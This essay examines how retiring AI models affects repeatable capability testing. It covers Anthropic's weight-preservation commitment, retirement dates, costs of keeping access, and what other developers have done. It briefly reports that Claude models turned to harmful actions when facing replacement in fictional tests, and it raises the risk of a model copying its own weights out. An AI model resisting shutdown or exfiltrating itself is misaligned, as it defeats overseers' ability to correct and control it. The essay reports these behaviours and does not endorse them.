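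Different safeguards are harder to correct for. If a developer tests B on X without filters and an outside group tests the public version on Y, B's refusals make Y look harder than it is when the two tests are linked. C can then appear too capable, as the example's table shows. Even when the same filter affects B and C equally, the errors don't cancel. Bridge runs should therefore use versions with the same safeguards, ideally with the filters switched off, and testers should report refusals separately. Saved transcripts can show which old runs ended in a refusal, but not whether the model would otherwise have succeeded.

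Old scores may also be too low because nobody tested the model with a modern scaffold. If a better scaffold would have raised A's score on X from 50% to 62%, C's lead would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. The original score is still the right one for estimating what people could do with A at the time, provided the testers used the best scaffold then available. To measure how much the models themselves have improved, a tester would have to rerun A with C's scaffold. None of the indirect methods can replace that run, so once A is retired, the measurement depends on whether the developer has kept the weights and is willing to run them.

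## What developers' preservation commitments restore

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, but not to run them for outsiders. It set out the promise on 4 November 2025 in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, which covers two groups of models:

- all models that it has released publicly
- all models that it deploys for significant internal use from then on.

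It will keep these weights for at least as long as the company exists. When it deprecates a model, it will also write a report on the model's deployment and interview the model about its own development and use. It will store the report and the interview with the weights but hasn't promised to publish either or to act on any preferences the model expresses.

Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy:

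- In tests, some Claude models have been motivated to take harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones.
- Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Of these reasons, only the lost research directly concerns testers, and storing a model's weights doesn't make that research possible again until somebody runs the model. Anthropic illustrated the first reason with Claude Opus 4. In fictional scenarios, the model usually argued for its survival by ethical means but turned to harmful behaviour when it had no other options. Outsiders can no longer repeat those scenarios through Anthropic's own service, because the company retired Opus 4 in June 2026.

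Anthropic says it can't avoid retirements yet because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models. Storing a model's weights is much cheaper. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. *Model weight preservation* gives three AI models' estimates of the cost of storing Claude Sonnet 4.5, all below $100 a year. Such estimates are weak evidence, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

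Anthropic has since added an exception to the promise for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It has also said it will try to find a way to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. Both provisions are in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have.

### Eight retirements and one exception

Anthropic has retired eight models from its own services since it made the commitment:

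| Date of retirement | Models |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Claude Opus 3 |
| 19 February 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | Claude Haiku 3 |
| 15 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 |
| 5 August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027, according to Anthropic.

Opus 3 appears to be the only one of the eight that Anthropic still offers in some form. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic announced that all paying users of its chat application could keep using the model and that others could request API access. It said it intended to grant requests liberally. But it did not commit to doing the same for later models, and it was still working out when and how it could.

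The API route is the useful one for testers, because the chat application adds its own system prompt and doesn't suit a test with hundreds of questions. A tester should confirm that the route is still open before planning around it, because in early December 2026 Anthropic's list of retirements showed Opus 3 as retired, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the recommended replacement and no mention of access by request.

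Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many people inside and outside the company were fond of its character and found it interesting to study. Those are good reasons, but a tester would probably have chosen a different model. Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so it can serve as an early reference point on older or easier tests, but it might solve none of the tasks in a new set of long hacking tasks. Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5 would probably solve some of them and so provide a better link between old and new results.

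Amazon or Google may still offer some of the other seven models to outside researchers, but that depends on those hosts' schedules, not on the preservation commitment. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but it has given no date. It acknowledges that, for now, researchers lose the models they need for comparative studies.

The interviews have already produced a disagreement that is hard to settle without access to the model. Anthropic tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and reported that the model felt generally neutral about its retirement. Several people who had used the model extensively didn't believe this was typical. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their objections. One had seen the model react with something like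 shock, and another suggested that outside interviewers would get different answers. Mowshowitz doubted that either side had found the model's "real" preferences, since a model adapts its style to the context, and he recommended combining many conversations from inside and outside the company.

Anthropic retired the model on 28 October 2025 and published its finding a week later, on 4 November. Anyone who wanted to repeat the interview with different wording therefore had to find another host or rely on old conversations. Anthropic has since standardised the interview, which could make results comparable across models. But if it interviews each model shortly before retirement and reports the result afterwards, outsiders will face the same problem each time.

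### Five parts of a repeatable test

Suppose that in 2029 a tester wants to give Claude Opus 4 a hacking test written that year, to compare it with a new model. She needs the weights, software that can run them, permission to use the model, a serving stack close enough to the original, and some evidence that it is the same model. The table compares what she would get under Anthropic's general promise, under the arrangement for Opus 3, and under a public release of the weights, like xAI's release of Grok 2.5.

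| What she needs | General promise | Claude Opus 3 | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, except in extreme cases | Yes | Yes, if she saves a copy |
| Software to run them | Not mentioned | Yes, while Anthropic serves the model | Available, but she has to keep it working |
| Access | A hope, with no date | On request | Yes, if she has the hardware |
| Original serving stack | No | Not promised | Not part of the weights |
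| Proof of identity | No | No | She can hash her copy, but can't prove the developer once served it |

Running a model from its saved weights requires a program that combines the numbers correctly, a tokenizer that splits text exactly as it did during training, and routines written for particular chips. *Model weight preservation* assumes that Anthropic will keep the model's architecture and the code that runs it. That assumption is reasonable because Anthropic describes the commitment as preserving its ability to bring models back, but the promise mentions only weights. By 2029 Anthropic may have replaced the chips that Opus 4 ran on. Its engineers would then have to adapt the software, and the new routines might round numbers differently.

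The old filters and routing are even less likely to survive. Anthropic reserves the right to change them while a snapshot is still in service, so it is unlikely to restore the 2025 versions four years later.

The tester can partly compensate by first repeating, on the revived model, a test that she or someone else ran on Opus 4 before it was retired. If Opus 4 originally solved 57 of 100 tasks and the revived version solves about as many, the changes in software and filters probably don't matter much for tasks of that kind, and she can go on to the new test. If it solves only 36, she should check how many tasks it refused before drawing any conclusion about its ability.

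Proving that a preserved model is the one that was retired is the same problem outsiders face when they try to match a safety report to a served model, and the same partial remedies apply. Outsiders can compare the model's answers with ones saved before retirement, and Anthropic could publish a hash of the weights on the day it retires a model.

A careful tester can at least partly work around a changed serving stack and weak proof that the model is the original, but not missing weights, software or access. Of those three, Anthropic has explicitly promised to preserve only the weights.

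### Versions that only evaluators saw

Some important safety results come from versions of a model that the public never used, and Anthropic's promise may not cover all of those versions. For example, AISI's first published results for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint, while members of Project Glasswing received a later one. If the early checkpoint doesn't count as publicly released, Anthropic has to keep it only if the company made "significant" use of it, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant".

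Anthropic's preservation promise probably covers the later checkpoint. Even if the limited distribution to Glasswing members wasn't a public release, the constitution describes the promise as covering models Anthropic has "deployed", a broader term than "publicly released".

A developer can make a version without safeguards by switching off the filters around the ordinary weights or by training a separate version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. In the first case, the promise covers the weights but not the setup. In the second, the weights are different, and Anthropic has to keep them under the promise only if it released the version or used it significantly. If Anthropic preserved only the released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, even an auditor allowed to run it might be unable to reproduce some of the dangerous-capability results that Anthropic got from internal snapshots.

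People who care about preservation for the models' own sake have less reason to worry about unreleased checkpoints. In *On Deprecations*, an essay from Anima Labs, Tessera and Janus (2025) oppose retiring released models but consider most discarded training versions a smaller loss, because few people ever interacted with them. For a tester, however, a version is worth keeping if someone has published a result about it. A developer could meet this need by keeping every checkpoint that it gives to an outside evaluator or uses for a score in a safety report. This would take far less storage than keeping every intermediate version from training.

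### What other developers have done

After the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. This was one observer's impression in late 2025, but it is consistent with the known promises from OpenAI and xAI, which are narrower than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's best-known preservation promise covers only GPT-4. When the company removed the model from ChatGPT in spring 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that OpenAI would keep the weights "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future", as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reports. He didn't say when the historians would get the weights, or whether they would also get the software to run the model. A developer later asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, only whether the company stores or deletes GPT-4o's weights, not for access to them.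 OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a general policy that answers the question.

OpenAI sometimes keeps a model available in one product after withdrawing it from another. It removed the GPT-4.5 preview from the API in July 2025 but kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for paying users until 27 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For almost a year, testers could type prompts to GPT-4.5 by hand but could not send them from a program through the API. OpenAI did the reverse with o3, removing it from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026 but keeping it in the API.

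Universities and companies with eligible ChatGPT accounts may be able to use older models a little longer. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, an administrator can switch these models on during a transition period. The selection varies between accounts and changes over time, so a group can use the arrangement to finish a study but can't rely on it for one planned for next year. The arrangement also doesn't affect the API. Dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which OpenAI offers only "in some cases", is closer to what testers need.

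OpenAI has also released open weights, but for new models. In early 2025, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had avoided proprietary techniques so that it could publish a useful model without revealing how models such as GPT-4o work. The gpt-oss models give testers a new fixed reference point, but testers can't use them to repeat a test of GPT-4o.

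xAI has gone further by releasing old models. It published the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Elon Musk called Grok 2.5 the company's best model of the previous year and promised that Grok 3 would follow within about six months, according to Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. The licence for Grok 2.5 limits commercial products based on it, as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* points out. That shouldn't trouble a university group that only wants to run tests, though a company that sells evaluations ought to read the terms.

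The promise about Grok 3 has been less reliable. In February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would still release the model (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model*, 2026). It seems that xAI still hadn't released it by the summer, but the evidence is only a summary of a Reddit discussion (*Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*), and xAI may have released the model since.

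A preservation promise matters less for Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's open models, because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights. Google's Gemini models are closed, and it is unclear what Google does with their weights after retirement.

### How expensive is access?

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that developers should keep the weights of old models. Simon Willison, who dismissed Anthropic's concern for model welfare as "bizarre science fiction", still said he was completely in favour of archiving them. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's commitment to do so an excellent first step but wanted the company to find a practical way to preserve access too. The cost of preserving access is a harder question.

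Mowshowitz divides the cost into two parts. Engineers have to keep each old model compatible with the company's current systems, and computers have to be available when someone sends a request. The company can leave the computers running, which is expensive, or start them on demand, which is slow. As a rough formula,

yearly cost of one old model = m + r × h

where m is the cost of maintaining its software, r the hourly cost of the computers and h the number of hours they run. With n similar models the total is n times as large, so Anthropic's claim that costs grow roughly linearly is reasonable. But the claim doesn't settle how large the cost per model has to be.

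If a machine that can run an old model costs $50 an hour, running it all year (8,760 hours) costs $438,000. Running it for two weeks a year (336 hours), about as long as METR needs for a full evaluation, costs $16,800. Anthropic could offer all eight models retired since the commitment for two weeks each year for about $134,000, less than a third of the cost of running one of them all year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* also appeared, similarly argued that running a model once a month would take negligible computing power, but added that the costs would be higher if the required software was difficult to install.

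That last point could change the answer, because a month of an engineer's time could easily cost more than two weeks of the machine, and the software will probably become harder to maintain as the model ages. Mowshowitz admitted that he didn't know the real costs to within a factor of ten, but he still thought developers should keep their major models available, if necessary at a high price and with slower service. Testers could accept both more easily than most customers, because they can plan their runs and don't need instant answers.

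Tessera and Janus also think software and complexity account for most of the cost. They propose letting Amazon Bedrock customers prepay for dedicated capacity, which they believe would require little work from Anthropic. They add that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in heavy demand on OpenRouter when Anthropic deprecated it, so Anthropic wasn't simply saving money by retiring an unpopular model.

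A developer short of chips may still have a good reason to retire a popular model. If customers switch to its successor, the same chips can serve one large group of users instead of two smaller ones, which makes sudden peaks in demand easier to handle. This argument applies to models with heavy traffic, and is a much weaker reason to refuse a research group two weeks' access to a model that nobody else is using.

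### Publishing old weights or giving them to a third party

Some of Anthropic's critics wanted it to publish its old weights. Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that this would be best for long-term safety. Publishing them would certainly be best for repeating tests, because independent groups could run the models without asking permission and no later policy change could take them away.

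Mowshowitz and Janus both consider publishing the weights unrealistic because it would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's caution with gpt-oss suggests that developers take this risk seriously. Publishing also risks misuse, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or fine-tune it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take the weights back. The models that most interest testers of dangerous capabilities are therefore among the riskiest to publish. The misuse risk should shrink once equally capable open models are available, but the old weights might still reveal secrets that the developer uses in newer models.

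A trusted third party could hold the weights without publishing them. Janus suggested that Anthropic could delegate the running of old models this way if it didn't want the expense. According to Tessera and Janus, people from Anima Labs and another organisation, Upward Spiral, have publicly offered to take part in a foundation that would preserve models and protect developers' secrets. Mowshowitz proposed, more narrowly, that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if the company closes before they're safe to release.

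A third party would help testers most if it could also approve access. A developer might hesitate to admit a group whose results could embarrass it, while an independent body could apply the same rules to everyone. But it would need its own expensive computers or a host it trusted, and it would have to keep the software working. It would also be another place someone could steal the weights from.

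Security is the main objection to keeping some weights at all. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström accepts that losing comparative studies is a real and fairly uncontroversial drawback of retirement. But he considers a case in which a developer discovers, months after release, that a model has extremely dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biological weapons. A thief might steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one might copy them out of the company. Häggström thinks Anthropic should delete the weights in such a case, and he finds the case plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to preserve weights.

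*Model weight preservation* finds this fairly convincing and recommends adding safety conditions. The constitution's exception for extreme cases may already allow deletion, though the only example it gives is a legal requirement. Yet researchers would have an unusually strong reason to study a model like the one Häggström describes, because they would want to know why the tests before release had missed its abilities and whether other models had them too. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping the weights offline in a high-security facility for a limited period, so that safety researchers could examine the model before it was permanently deleted. This wouldn't allow testing over many years, but it would let researchers run the most important tests and save the transcripts.

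### Has preserved access led to any research?

There is little evidence yet that keeping closed models after retirement has made new studies possible. Anthropic cited no such studies when it announced the arrangement for Opus 3 in February 2026, but the model had been retired for less than two months, and researchers may have used it since. A paper based on such use would need to give the date of its runs, because readers can't tell from the name "Claude 3 Opus" alone whether the tests took place before or after the model was retired in January 2026.

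OpenAI's earlier research access programme for Codex may have let some groups complete studies that they would otherwise have abandoned, but Angermeir and colleagues still couldn't rerun the experiments in one of the papers that relied on the model. Such access may end before anyone tries to check the finished paper.

The benefits of holding the weights are much clearer for open models. Chauvin and colleagues, for instance, tested their detection methods on altered versions of open models, which they couldn't have made from a closed model available only through an API. Such work supports the general case for access to weights, but it doesn't show how well a revived closed model would reproduce its old results.

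A group with access to Opus 3 could repeat a published test from 2024, using the original questions and settings, and compare the new answers with saved ones. The comparison would indicate how much the system surrounding the model has changed in two years. Earlier versions of Anthropic's request format still accept a temperature setting for models as old as Opus 3, so the group should be able to repeat even a test run at temperature 0.
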